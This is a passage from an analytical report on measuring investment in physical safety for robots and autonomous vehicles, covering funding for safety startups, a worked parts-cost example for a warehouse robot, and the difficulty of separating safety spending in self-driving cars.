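| --- | --- | --- | --- |
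| FORT Robotics | August 2025 | Safety controls for machines | 18.9 |
| Sonair | September 2025 | Ultrasonic safety sensor | 6.0 |
| Algorized | February 2026 | Detection of people near robots | 13.0 |
| SafeWorld | October 2026 | Simulated safety tests | 12.2 |
| FORT Robotics | October 2026 | Safety controls for machines | 20.0 |
| Aptly | December 2026 | Testing of self-driving systems | 0.6 |
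| Total | | | 70.7 |

The first FORT round could easily appear twice on such a list. FORT Robotics (2025) announced an additional $18.9 million for its Series B, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly’s Fort Robotics raises $19 million to control ‘emerging humanoids’* (2025) rounds the same amount up. FORT also announced that it had raised $60.5 million in total, which a careless reader could mistake for the size of the round.

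The second comes from Evertiq's *FORT Robotics secures $20 million in additional funding* (2026). An analyst should confirm that investors received shares for it, since the total falls to $50.7 million if it was a loan. The Sonair figure is from Odland's *Sonair raises $6M to accelerate rollout* (2025), and the Algorized figure is from GGBA's *Algorized raises USD 13 million to advance Physical AI for industrial robotics* (2026). IO+'s *Testing how well AI drives* (2026) reports that Aptly, a Dutch startup, raised €500,000, which the table converts at about $1.15 per euro.

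The $70.7 million is a minimum, because these six rounds did not come from a systematic search and the list probably misses companies in China, where several of the largest robotics deals took place. FORT accounts for 55% of that amount. Both 2025 rounds fell in the third quarter and made up 0.4% of PitchBook's robotics total for that quarter.

Exein is the most important exclusion. It protects robots against attack, which is AI security under the definitions used here. There is a reasonable case for counting this as physical safety, because an attacker who takes control of a robot could hurt someone with it. Including Exein would raise the total to about $341 million, and its round would account for 79% of that. Boop, a startup that plans to insure robots, is easier to exclude because insurance pays after an accident, although insurers may well end up demanding safer robots.

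### Estimating the extra cost for a robot maker

Most physical safety work probably happens inside companies that make robots, so a list of safety specialists would leave it out. The extra-cost rule suits machines fairly well, because an engineer can estimate what each part would cost in the same machine without the safety function.

Vision Systems Design's *3D Ultrasonic Sensing Technology Could Boost Robot Safety Performance* argues that the cost of sensor packages will be critical if robots are to share spaces with people. But published prices are scarce. Sonair advertises its sensor at "a fraction of LiDAR's cost" (lidar is laser distance sensing) and gives no price. All the prices in this example, a warehouse robot that costs $100,000 to build, are therefore assumptions.

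| Part | With safety ($) | Without ($) | Extra ($) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two laser scanners | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Controller | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Brakes and emergency stops | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 88,000 | 88,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 91,500 | 8,500 |

The "without" column is necessary because the robot would still need scanners to find its way, a controller to run it and brakes to stop at a shelf. Counting the full price of the safety-rated parts would give $12,000, which is 41% too high.

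The robot maker from the first section raised $200 million and had a safety share of 5%. Suppose it spends part of the round on building 400 robots and the rest on engineering, sales and a factory over two years.

| Item | Assumption | Safety cost ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra parts | 400 robots at $8,500 | 3.4 |
| Safety engineers | 10 people at $200,000 a year | 4.0 |
| Simulation and physical tests | Two years | 1.6 |
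| Certification | Staff time and outside assessors | 1.0 |
| Total | | 10.0 |

These items account for the 5%. Safety is 8.5% of the robot's cost, but applying that share to the whole round would give $17 million, which is too high because some of the round goes to sales and the factory. Counting only the extra parts gives 1.7%, which is too low because it leaves out the engineers. If the company also spends $3 million on remote operators, that belongs on a separate line unless someone has recorded why the operators were called.

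The number of safety engineers is the most important assumption. With 20 instead of 10, the share is 7%. Job advertisements and staff profiles give some evidence of that number, whereas a customer or competitor can identify a robot's parts by taking it apart.

With this method, measured safety investment can fall when safety equipment gets cheaper, even if the robots are just as safe. If the price of a safety-rated scanner fell from $4,000 to $2,000 and nothing else changed, the extra cost per robot would drop to $4,500 and the safety share of the round to 4.2%. If companies like Sonair succeed in making cheap sensors, measured safety investment could fall while more robots carry safety sensors.

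The extra cost of safety can even be negative, depending on which machine is used for comparison. SafeWorld says that companies unsure of their robots put them in cages and limit their speed, which reduces what the robots can do. Suppose the customer would have to buy a $12,000 fence for each robot without safety sensors. Adding $8,500 of safety parts would then save $3,500 overall, before counting any extra output. In MassRobotics' *Algorized Secures Series A to Build the Edge-Native Nervous System*, one of Algorized's investors makes this point by calling most safety tech "an insurance policy" and Algorized "a growth asset."

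The sensors stop the robot when someone steps in front of it, even if they also pay for themselves. The table of parts therefore compares the robot with an unprotected one, although few customers would buy that version and many countries wouldn't allow its sale.

A rough total for the industry can show whether this embedded spending matters. Companies in PitchBook's industrial and logistics segments raised $7.1 billion in 2025. If 5% of that went to safety, the total would be $355 million, and a range of 2% to 8% would give $142 million to $568 million. Those percentages are guesses, but even the lowest gives about twice the $70.7 million that the listed specialists raised over a longer period. The calculation should exclude the defence segment, or at least list it separately, because many military drones are built to cause damage, though they may have features that protect their operators.

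### When safety and function use the same parts

A parts list misses safety spending when the safety function needs no extra parts. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A two-legged robot would fall over if it simply cut its power, so it presumably kneels to stop in a stable position. It does this with the same kinds of motors, joints and sensors that it needs for its work, so a parts list would show almost no extra cost. The real cost is the time engineers spent designing and testing the behaviour, which Agility could work out from its own records but an outsider couldn't.

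Safety investment is even harder to measure in self-driving cars. The perception system uses cameras, other sensors and software to detect pedestrians, but also to detect lanes, traffic lights and the car in front. Its safety share can't be estimated by comparing prices with a self-driving car that lacks the system, because a car without it can't drive itself. Comparing prices with an ordinary car driven by a person doesn't work either, because that would count the entire cost of automation as safety.

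A more sensible comparison would be with a self-driving car that is exactly as safe as an average human driver. Anything a company spends to make its car safer than that is extra safety spending. Nobody outside the companies knows what the baseline car would cost, and even measuring a car's safety takes a lot of driving. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do better. Many of those miles would also carry paying passengers, so the cost of driving them would be partly for safety testing and partly for running the service.

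Some spending on vehicle safety can be separated from other development spending. A car with no driver needs backup brakes, steering and computers in case the main ones fail, and a company can price these as extra parts. This work falls largely under ISO 26262, which deals with faults. ISO 21448 covers cases where everything works as designed but the system still fails to recognise, say, a person pushing a bicycle. Fixing that requires better perception, which also makes the car a better product. A reasonable estimate would count the backup systems, the staff who ride along during tests and the dedicated safety teams, and list perception separately as spending that serves both safety and the product.

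Guessing what share of funding goes to safety is particularly risky here because the rounds are so large. *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), by the venture firm F-Prime, puts private funding for self-driving vehicles at $8.4 billion in 2024 and $0.9 billion in 2025, followed by a $16 billion round for Waymo in early 2026. Each percentage point of Waymo's round is $160 million, more than double the total for the specialists. A fixed share of 5% would give safety investment of $420 million in 2024, $45 million in 2025 and at least $800 million in 2026. Waymo's safety work presumably continued through 2025, so most of the swing only reflects when the company raised money. Spreading each round over the years it covers, as with multi-year grants, would remove much of the swing.

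Few companies are involved, so an analyst can practically check them by hand. CB Insights' *Lots of AI data* counts ten deals for autonomous driving systems in the first quarter of 2026, and three companies, Waymo, Wayve and Waabi, together raised $18 billion. If an analyst could get those three to disclose their spending on backup systems, test staff and safety teams, the disclosures would be better evidence for most of that money than any keyword search or fixed percentage.
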